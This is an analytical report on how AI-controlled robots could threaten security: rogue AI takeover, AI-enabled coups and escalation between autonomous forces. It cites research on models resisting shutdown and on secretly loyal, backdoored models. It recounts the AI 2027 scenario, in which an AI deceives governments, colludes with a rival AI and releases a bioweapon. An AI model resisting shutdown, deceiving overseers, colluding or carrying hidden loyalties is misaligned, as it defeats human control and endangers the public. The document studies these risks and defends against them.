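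Clear instructions don't always work, though. Schlatter et al. (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time, even when explicitly told not to. The rate varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions. Both findings can be right, because telling a model not to interfere with shutdown is different from telling it that shutdown takes priority over its task.

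A robot that blocks its off switch to finish a patrol could hurt someone, whatever the reason. But the full argument requires an agent that hides a lasting aim and works towards it for months, which is very different behaviour. There is good evidence that agents do things nobody authorised, but little evidence on whether they would pursue such plans for long.

### How AI agents would get command of machines

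An AI agent can take control of robots by breaking in through shared software, as a human attacker would. It is simpler for people to give the agent control, and they already do. Large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, as Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The AI systems in AI 2027 also get their robots with permission. The American AI, Agent-5, convinces the US military that China is using AI to develop terrifying new weapons, and promises to supply weapons that can resist them. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Senior American officers put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop, and Agent-5 gets a larger role in the armed forces and the arms industry. At this stage, each government's fear of the other is enough to get the AI systems this access, and Agent-5 doesn't hack anything.

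Whether people can cut an AI off from the robots it controls depends partly on where the AI runs. If a model in a data centre steers robots over the internet, cutting the connection separates it from all of them. A model on the robot's own computer could still control the robot, but it has to fit on that computer and run off the robot's battery, so it will usually be less capable than one in a data centre. That is one reason Vermeer and colleagues single out robots with powerful onboard computers.

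This premise requires the fewest assumptions of the four, because owners have good commercial and military reasons to connect AI to their machines. An AI in charge of a few robot dogs has very little power, so the argument also depends on there being many capable robots.

### Power, repair and factories

Robots have to recharge, they wear out, and their spare parts come from factories that people run. The AI also depends on people, since its data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Workers could defeat a robot uprising without combat by shutting off the power.

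RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, according to The Sociable: the aim of doing so, access to key machines and infrastructure, powers of persuasion, and the ability to survive without humans to maintain it. Michael Vermeer, who also led the RAND paper on hijacked robots, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy to bring about. This is consistent with the hijacking paper, because robots could cause a national disaster that falls far short of killing everyone.

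In reply, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI could take billions of years to carry out its plans, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. But this assumes that the AI has already made itself secure. As long as it needs people to keep the power stations running, they have a chance to stop it. The reply therefore has to explain how an AI could stop depending on people before anyone intervened.

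In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 waits while people build robots for it. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it behaves well and gains influence instead. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories, where AI does the planning and governments waive most regulations. Much of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy could double in about a year even without trading with the rest of the world. The two countries' AI systems then make a deal without their governments' knowledge. The scenario ends with the AI releasing a bioweapon, but only once there are enough robots to replace the people it kills.

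### How fast the robots could come

The plausibility of a million robots a month depends on which machines count as robots. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, or more than a million a month. It made only about 16,000 humanoids that year, so making a million a month would require a 750-fold increase.

Both production figures come from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They estimate how many robots the world could be producing by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027.

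| Machine | Made in 2025 | Achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Humanoid robot production is limited by how fast factories can be built. Even with unlimited money, a new one takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Production is also limited by the supply of parts, particularly precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer the world now makes went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach 12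 million a year during 2030. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because very few humanoids are made today and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

If AI 2027's robots are mostly humanoids, production in the story reaches 12 million a year in 2028. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million plausible two years later, in 2030. They assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead assume that a million superintelligent AI systems manage the work and convert factories about five times faster than countries did in the Second World War, a figure they call very uncertain. Anyone who doubts that intelligence can speed up construction that much has good reason to doubt the story's date too.

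Binder's estimate rests on a weaker assumption about AI, that systems can do the work people do at a competitive cost, without superintelligence or new technology. He uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Building many more factories today would achieve little, because there would be no workers to staff them. If factories could make the workers too, most output could go into further growth. Binder finds that physical production could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

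Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He also says that current AI is not close to being capable of all this, so his estimate describes what would follow a breakthrough and doesn't predict when one will happen.

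His work supports an important part of the loss-of-control argument. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, so companies would build robots as fast as they could without an AI having to trick them into it. But thousands of companies buying robots for their own purposes would not automatically create a force that one AI could command. They would come close only if most of the robots relied on the same software or AI model.

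Binder's reply to sceptics about growth also shows why an AI might depend on people for a long time. He argues that if robots could do all but one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of human workers. Needing people for the remaining tasks may be only a minor obstacle to growth, but it would be a serious weakness for an AI trying to resist shutdown. If one of those tasks is essential, such as repairing power lines, the people who do it could stop the whole system by refusing to work.

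Nothing in these estimates suggests that today's robots could keep an AI running against people's wishes. The third premise could become true after years of building robots, which would be plainly visible throughout. But the robots would also be profitable and militarily useful, so governments might see them and not want to stop building them.

### Whether such an AI would need robots at all

Some critics would object that an AI does not need robots to be dangerous. An AI that can hack could cut off a city's water and electricity, and one that can persuade could get people to act for it. AI 2027 itself supports this view. Agent-5 gains most of its power through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and it directs human construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The final weapon in the scenario is biological. Kokotajlo and Lifland think such an AI would be unlikely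 to escape from its data centre, because the risk of discovery would outweigh the benefits.

The objection is right that robots are only one of several ways an AI could cause harm. It is weaker on whether an AI could survive without people. In AI 2027, the AI releases its bioweapon only after robots can replace its maintenance workers, because killing them sooner would destroy the AI too. An AI might also keep people working for it through pay, threats or deception, and could then stay in control with very few robots. Its control would be less stable, however, because it would last only as long as the workers cooperated.

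Counting the robots in a country would therefore give officials little idea of how much damage a rogue AI could do this year, but a better idea of whether cutting the power will still work in ten years.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues at RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to find out how a government might respond. They ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players in each two-hour session and 50 in all. The players acted as senior US officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, with technology and world politics much as they were at the time of the exercise.

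In turn 1, a massive cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world and can't say who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

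Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to do next.

Before that confirmation, the players had to judge who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer.

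| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly before the agents spread | Essential partner |

The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China around Taiwan while seeking its deep cooperation against an AI spreading through both countries' networks. Guessing wrong about who was responsible for an incident could be disastrous. If Washington blamed China for something rogue agents had done, it would lose the partner it most needed and might start a war. If it blamed rogue agents for a Chinese attack, it might open its networks to the attacker and leave Taiwan exposed.

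Players wanted to know whether AI agents were responsible and, if so, where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether they had been released accidentally or deliberately. For example, agents built in China might have escaped from a laboratory there, or the Chinese government might have sent them.

Until the players knew who was responsible, they looked for steps that would make sense in any case. These included strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

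### What the players could not do

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need help from companies, including some abroad, because many robots are imported. The machines might also need built-in shutdown devices.

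Players also lacked a way to examine an unfamiliar AI quickly. Most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so some players suggested a standing arrangement with AI laboratories. In turn 2, every group wanted to strike at the rogue agents, but none knew how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and could destroy some of the systems the players were trying to save.

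All four groups wanted backup systems for infrastructure, a channel to China set up in advance, and ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that any response would rely on. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for recovery.

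Many players thought that once the agents had spread as far as they had in turn 2, an effective response might be nearly impossible, and that most of the useful work had to happen beforehand. This supports the fourth premise, mainly by showing what officials lack. The exercise didn't measure how fast a government would act, because the players covered a week of crisis in two hours and didn't have to wait for real agencies or companies.

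### How much the exercise can show

Smith and colleagues decided in advance that the agents would have spread around the world by turn 2, whatever the players recommended in turn 1, so the exercise can't show whether an early shutdown would have contained them. It also isn't evidence that AI agents would attack in the first place, because RAND assumed an attack in order to study the response. Despite the scenario's name, robots were only part of it, and much of what the players asked for would be just as useful after a cyberattack that involved no robots.

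Four runs are too few to separate a general pattern from the views of particular groups, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. RAND also had no comparison group that learned in turn 1 who was responsible, so it could not measure how much that knowledge changed players' advice. The finding about attribution is based on what players said they would do in each case, which note-takers recorded and RAND analysts then selected from.

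The choice of players also limits the findings. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one person with government experience and nine junior analysts. RAND chose many of the players because they worked on AI policy or were interested in it, so they may have taken the idea of rogue AI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Part of the funding came from donors such as Open Philanthropy, which also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.

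All the players represented the United States. Every group concluded that it would need China's help, but nobody played the Chinese government, which might have suspected an American attack or refused to give foreigners access to its networks.

Another game offers some support on the question of speed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Government policy in those games tended to be slow and reactive. The larger number of sessions strengthens the evidence, but the findings are the recollections of the three people who ran the games, and the games focused on competition between developers, with robots at most a side issue.

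RAND had run 52 game sessions across nine scenarios by the time it published the first report in the series. Girven, writing for RAND, describes the games' purpose as preparedness rather than prediction, so a list of missing tools is useful even if the scenario never happens. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. RAND could test whether faster attribution leads to better decisions by giving that ability to only some groups and keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

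## Soldiers as a check on power, and forces that need few of them

Robots can also threaten a country while obeying every order. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI in place of human supporters. The AI only has to carry out instructions that soldiers or officials might have refused, so it needs no aims of its own.

### Why rulers need other people

A president can't occupy a parliament building alone. The order goes to a general, then to colonels and captains, and finally to a few hundred soldiers, while other people drive the trucks and run the radio network. Any of them can refuse openly, and most have quieter options. An officer can ask for the order in writing, a driver can take a wrong turn, and a clerk can call a journalist.

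Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If robots replace the units that 18 of them lead, the plot needs only two commanders, and the chance rises to 81 percent.

Real commanders' decisions depend on one another's. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers facing a coup mostly want to join the winning side and avoid fighting one another, so each watches for signs of what the rest will do. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations to help make their success look inevitable. A few early refusals or successes can spread through an army. Robots that simply follow orders would not wait to see which side was winning.

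### Moscow, Seoul and Beijing

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday home. They sent tanks into Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The plotters formally commanded millions of soldiers, but officers of Alpha, the KGB unit chosen for the assault, refused to attack, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The coup collapsed within three days.

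President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but the soldiers hesitated. The head of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order from Yoon to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. Yoon denied giving the order. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 lawmakers who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law.

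In June 1989, Chinese troops obeyed orders to act against the protesters in Beijing and killed at least hundreds of people. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, had refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters. His refusal achieved little because the authorities could replace him, and his army went into the city under other officers. The authorities later imprisoned Xu.

Famous cases of refusal may not be typical. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled a widely used dataset of coups, counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. So plotters often find enough people to obey them. Refusals don't account for all the failures, since plots also fail when someone leaks them or the plotters are incompetent.

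Studies of mass protest look more directly at defection, when soldiers or police refuse orders or change sides. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security forces defected, but large defections happened in only about half of the successful ones. Part of this link probably exists because soldiers desert a government they already expect to fall. Defection therefore seems to matter a great deal, but these studies don't show how often it decides the outcome by itself.

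### The argument that AI could remove this check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would make coups likelier even in established democracies, where they have been rare. Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems come to outperform top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers.
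2. Armed forces deploy such systems widely, or somebody builds a robot force in secret.
3. One person or a small group gains control of enough of them.
4. That group uses them, and nobody else can stop it in time.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the first premise requires AI far more capable than it was in April 2025, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought this could plausibly happen within five or ten years. The necessary abilities may not all arrive together, and AI is much further along in hacking than in doing soldiers' work. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but a low price won't make robots useful to a plotter if they can't do tasks such as searching a building.

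Davidson and colleagues expect competition between armies to drive deployment, but the second premise doesn't require the whole army to consist of robots. A few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so an army that has automated only the units around its capital could already be vulnerable.

Most of the report is about the third premise. It identifies three risk factors: AI loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI for a few people.

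### Machines loyal to one leader

A leader may want obedient machines even without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military crisis pushes officials to buy robot soldiers quickly. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which comes first, and this gap might go unnoticed until he gives an illegal order.

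Human soldiers face the same conflict, but their own judgement and fear of punishment may lead them to different decisions, while robots running the same model will probably all make the same one.

AI systems may show some favouritism even if nobody asks for it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading AI models recommended investments for a fictional company. The models tended to favour what benefited the chief executive personally, without being instructed to. This is useful evidence that a reporting relationship can bias an AI system, but it doesn't show that a model would help its supervisor commit a crime, which is a much bigger step than skewing investment advice in the supervisor's favour.

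Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned that autonomous weapons could let one person command an enormous force without the safeguards that human armies provide, according to Business Today's March report *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). He published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI, in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

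Amodei gives the reason in another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let a government entrench its power, whereas professionally trained people are more likely to object. He accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but wants to ban their use at home, including by police. He claims only that people are "more likely" to object, which is consistent with what happened in Beijing.

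### Secret loyalties

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, like the one a supplier might build into its robots. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term only for loyalties that someone instilled intentionally, which excludes strange aims a model develops by accident.

Secret loyalties can be narrow or broad. A patrol robot might halt when it hears a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally. An AI that manages army supplies might decide for itself, over several years, when to send spare parts to officers who favour whoever it secretly serves. The patrol robot's trigger is hard to find because a tester would have to guess the phrase. The supply system acts more often and so leaves more evidence, but each decision may look like an ordinary mistake.

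In 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that developers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into AI. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download. These loyalties can escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's answers. The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That case shows one person's influence over a product, but not that anyone deliberately hid a loyalty in it.

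According to Forethought, an executive at a leading AI company is best placed to insert a secret loyalty. Suppose the executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model helps to build the one after it. When an army audits a robot controller based on the third model, the tampering is two generations old and no human engineer saw it happen.

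Kwon and colleagues nonetheless think the threat can be addressed, partly because a secret loyalty always favours somebody in particular, which gives auditors something specific to look for.

### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A small group might have sole access to the most capable AI systems. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues expect this delay to matter more if AI speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then be a very large advantage. Rising costs or a government takeover of AI research might also reduce the number of leading projects.

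The group could use superior hacking tools to seize robots that the army already owns. This would work like a fleet takeover, except that the attackers might hold government office. The group could also design weapons and build a private force. That would be hard to keep secret, because neighbours and power companies would notice a new factory. Converting an existing drone plant would be faster and much easier to explain.

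### From buying robots to seizing power

The simplest route to a coup is to make the robots loyal to one leader, which requires neither hacking nor hidden code. The table shows how an imaginary president could do this. It draws on scenarios in the Forethought report, but some details and the list of people who could stop him are inferences.

| Stage | What the president does | Who could still stop him |
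|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Cites a foreign threat to speed up buying armed robots | Legislators who approve the money and officers who set the requirements |
| Training | Has the robots trained to obey him, with no clear rule for illegal orders | Engineers, auditors and military lawyers |
| Replacement | Replaces the human units around the capital first | Generals who insist on keeping some of those units |
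| Command | Sends orders straight from his office to the robots | The officers he has bypassed, and the courts |
| Seizure | Declares an emergency and orders the robots to close parliament | Operators, anyone with a working off switch, and nearby human troops |
| Consolidation | Uses AI to replace civil servants and workers who go on strike | People whose work AI still can't do |

Fewer people can stop the president as the reasons to do so become clearer. At the start, thousands of people could object, but buying robots during a crisis is legal and may be sensible. By the time the robots surround parliament, what is happening is obvious, but perhaps only a few dozen people can still stop it. Legislative oversight therefore has to work while the president's actions still look reasonable.

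The president may also start without any plan to seize power. Davidson and colleagues suggest that many leaders would be opportunists who act only if they find themselves with the means. If so, keeping human units near the capital could prevent a coup even before anyone has planned one.

### Losing dependence on citizens without a coup

A government can also stop needing its citizens without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, voters may keep their formal rights but lose much of the influence that made governments respect those rights.

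Over 20 years, a democracy could replace conscripts with robots and most office workers with AI, and come to raise most of its revenue by taxing AI companies. Elections would continue throughout, and there would be no coup and nobody to arrest. By the end, a general strike would barely slow the economy, and the government could put down a protest without asking any soldiers to take part.

Tom Davidson argues in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that healthy, empowered citizens have benefited countries by making them more competitive, and that AI could remove that benefit. The Forethought report compares the effect to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't need to tax their people.

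Two cases weaken the claim that governments serve only the people they need. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. But it was already one when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens economically. Democracies also look after retired people, who vote but neither fight nor work. These cases don't fully refute the claim, because the countries involved still have human soldiers and police.

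Auditing robots for secret loyalties would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, because in that case the robots serve the lawful government as intended. But the two dangers can add up, because a leader planning a coup has less to fear in a country that no longer depends on its workers.

### Several states at once

No robot-backed coup has happened, so analysts can only infer whether one would make others more likely. Plotters elsewhere might copy a successful method and could perhaps buy the same equipment. Neighbouring governments that feared the new regime might rush robots into service, leaving less time to check whom the robots obeyed. But a coup could also lead other countries to tighten their controls, as an industry sometimes does after an early failure in one country.

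Past coups are of little help in judging whether coups carried out with robots would spread between countries. *Are Coups Really Contagious?* (2018), by Michael Miller, Michael Joseph and Dorothy Ohl, found little evidence that ordinary coups spread. The military coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 may reflect the poverty and armed insurgencies these neighbours share rather than contagion. Robots might make coups more likely to spread, because equipment is easier to export than disloyal officers.

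A supplier with customers in several states might spread the same secret loyalty to all of their forces. This is also an inference. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes the closest published claim, warning that a state could gain substantial geopolitical leverage by subverting a widely deployed American model while the United States remained largely unaware. That claim concerns one foreign government and one country's AI, but the reasoning extends to a robot maker that sells the same controller to ten armies.

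Most plotters could not rule ten countries at once. They would more plausibly help a friendly general take over one customer state, or immobilize several armies during a war. But if a robot turned on its owner in one country, the other nine would learn that theirs might do the same. Whoever secretly controls the robots therefore has a reason to wait for a very large gain or to use every fleet on the same day.

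More customers also mean more chances of discovery. If ten states each ran an independent audit with a 10 percent chance of finding the loyalty, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The discovery would help the other states only if the state that made it told them. If all ten relied on a single audit from the supplier, the chance would stay at 10 percent.

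Davidson and colleagues argue that if AI progress gave one country extreme dominance, a coup there could effectively put the plotters in charge of other countries. Even a state with excellent controls on its own robots would then depend on the controls in the United States or China.

### Whether people could still refuse

Robots need technicians and operators, who can refuse orders as soldiers can. Most of Ukraine's ground robots still have human operators, so an army of such machines would need thousands of willing people. This check weakens as each person supervises more robots. A force of 1,000 robots needs 1,000 operators if each steers one, but only ten if each supervises 100, and a ruler can find ten loyal people much more easily than 1,000.

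Technicians may also be too slow to stop a coup. Their refusal to repair robots may disable a force over several weeks, but a coup can succeed overnight. A strike would have more effect if the robots needed a person's approval each day to keep working. Without that requirement, it would mainly threaten the new regime's ability to stay in power, and Forethought warns that the regime might by then have AI to do the strikers' work.

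A second objection is that dictators already find loyal troops. The Chinese government did in 1989, so robots would add little to its ability to use force against a crowd. They would change more in established democracies, where Davidson and colleagues attribute the rarity of coups to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers share it. Robots could still help a dictator by replacing his guards. Guards who are strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him, so he has to keep paying and watching them. Robot guards would remove that danger if the ruler could trust whoever built them, but that is harder when a builder could give them secret loyalties.

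Rival agencies might also hold their own robots. If the army's machines surrounded parliament, the police or a regional government could send theirs to defend it. Rulers have long used human forces this way. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) finds that keeping armed forces outside the regular army's command makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. But creating a new rival force can provoke the army into attempting a coup, and a failed coup can turn into a civil war.

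Rival robot forces would also offer little protection if they ran the same software. This is one reason Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers and dividing the authority to give orders.

### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Designers could try to give robots a soldier's ability to refuse orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. The proposal covers any illegal act an agent could commit, from fraud to murder, and is not specific to robots or coups.

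Cullen O'Keefe explained on a Lawfare podcast that what he calls AI henchmen are perfectly loyal and will break the law for the person they serve. A law-following AI, by contrast, serves that person only within legal limits. If a president ordered it to, a law-following robot would patrol a border, but it would refuse to arrest the opposition without legal grounds.

Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes combining approval before an agent enters service with penalties after a violation, including liability for the people who direct it. Approval matters far more in a coup, because plotters who win will control the courts that were supposed to punish them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that AI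 agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before entrusting them with government power.

It is difficult to verify that a robot will refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that engineers can't make illegal conduct impossible, as they might with ordinary software, because a trained model doesn't follow fixed rules that someone can read. It may refuse an illegal order in 1,000 tests and then obey when a general words it differently. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that an AI might follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, which are hard to apply to a machine.

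Even a robot that always obeyed the law would need some way to determine what the law was. The Forethought report considers several options and finds a danger in each. If robots follow what the people who wrote their rules meant, those people gain power through intentions that nobody else can see. If robots defer completely to a court or committee, its members could stage the coup themselves. If robots interpret the text on their own, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

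Amodei suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch, training the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight, or both. An off switch doesn't depend on the robots' legal reasoning, but the court or panel has to act before the robots finish their task.

That would be hard, as the events in Seoul show. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, so Yoon's order looked somewhat legal when the soldiers set out. The Constitutional Court ruled against him four months later, but the robots would have had to decide within two and a half hours, while the president told them the order was legal. In Beijing, the premier had formally declared martial law before the killings, and the government that gave the orders also controlled the courts. A robot that followed the law as that government defined it might have opened fire.

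A narrow rule could work better than a general duty to follow the law. For example, a rule that robots must never stop legislators from entering their own parliament would have prohibited them from carrying out Yoon's order, without anyone having to decide whether martial law was legal. Inspectors could also test such a rule in advance. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar strict rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, but warn that such rules have dangerous edge cases. Plotters could claim that the people outside parliament were foreign agents, and the robots would need some way to check.

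O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step. If a robot can refuse its commander, an enemy might trick it into refusing a lawful order during a war. Generals will therefore have a defensible reason to ask for robots that simply obey.

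## Escalation when rival states field autonomous forces at the same time

Robots that always obey their commanders can still help start a war that no government wanted. Escalation, an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict, can result just from two armies reacting to each other, without a hijacker, a rogue AI or a plotter.

### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is deliberate when leaders choose a step because it is bigger than the last one. For example, a government might order a drone swarm to sink a rival's patrol boats so that the rival gives up an island.

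Escalation is accidental when it results from something nobody ordered. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame built around such an accident. In the scenario, a US carrier group near Taiwan uses a new autonomous weapon, which misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia.

Escalation is inadvertent when a state does what it meant to do, but its rival sees the act as far more serious than the state intended. A navy might send 50 robot boats along a disputed coast to take pictures, and the other side might mistake them for the start of a landing. More testing of the boats would not prevent this mistake, because the boats worked as intended.

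### Why a clash could grow before anyone decides that it should

The argument for a new danger from autonomous forces has three premises:

1. States deploy the systems early because they fear being late.
2. The systems react faster than leaders can.
3. Rivals can't test their systems against each other beforehand, so nobody knows how they will interact.

If all three are true, a clash can become large before any leader has decided that it should. This also requires that the machines have permission to answer an attack with more force, a condition that usually goes unstated. Robots that may only dodge, retreat or shoot down incoming missiles can react in milliseconds without making the fight much bigger.

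A simple game shows how fear alone can make the first premise true. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to deploy now or wait for better testing, and score the outcomes as follows.

| A state's choice | Its score if the rival waits | Its score if the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Deploy | 2 | 1 |

Both states do best if both wait. With these scores, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to wait too. Suppose that deploying late would mean losing a war, so the score for waiting while the rival deploys falls from 0 to −8. A state should then wait only if it is more than 90 percent sure its rival will wait. Both will probably deploy, even though neither government has become more aggressive.

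Some governments do seem to reason this way. Semafor reports that other NATO countries besides Britain are debating whether to relax their rules on human control. China and Russia had given 2028 to 2030 as the target for starting to automate their forces on a large scale, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). But armies also have selfish reasons to be careful. Semafor cites a senior American special operations officer who wants to be sure that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

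The third premise is the easiest to defend, because armies have trouble testing even their own robots together. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents them from contacting anyone. Each drone might have passed every test when tested alone. CNAS recommends that programmes share simulation tools and agree on standards for how their systems behave around one another.

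Enemies are unlikely to do either. Suppose two rivals each have ten types of autonomous system. Each state can test the 45 possible pairs among its own types, but another 100 pairs combine one type from each side, and nobody can test those in advance with the real software. According to the Czech news channel ČT24, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, says that for many military AI systems, even scientists don't know exactly how the system reaches its decisions, and that this raises the risk of misjudgment and unintended escalation.

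Competitors' automated systems have already interacted badly in finance. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically halted trading in one key contract for five seconds, but no one has the authority to halt two armies in this way. The comparison is imperfect, because a drone usually destroys itself when it attacks, while a trading program can keep selling at almost no cost.

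### A worked example

Suppose side A answers every attack with one 1.2 times as strong, and side B answers with one 1.1 times as strong. Neither policy looks reckless, since each commander only wants to hit back a little harder than he was hit. Each round, in which both sides respond once, multiplies the intensity by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. After eight rounds the intensity is 1.32⁸, or about 9.2 times the original level, and after nine rounds it is about 12.2 times.

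Nine rounds contain 18 responses. How long they take depends entirely on the time per response.

| Time per response | Time for nine rounds | What leaders could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 minutes | Perhaps answer the telephone |
| 18 minutes | 5 hours 24 minutes | Meet once or twice with poor information |
| 12 hours | 9 days | Investigate, negotiate and consult allies |

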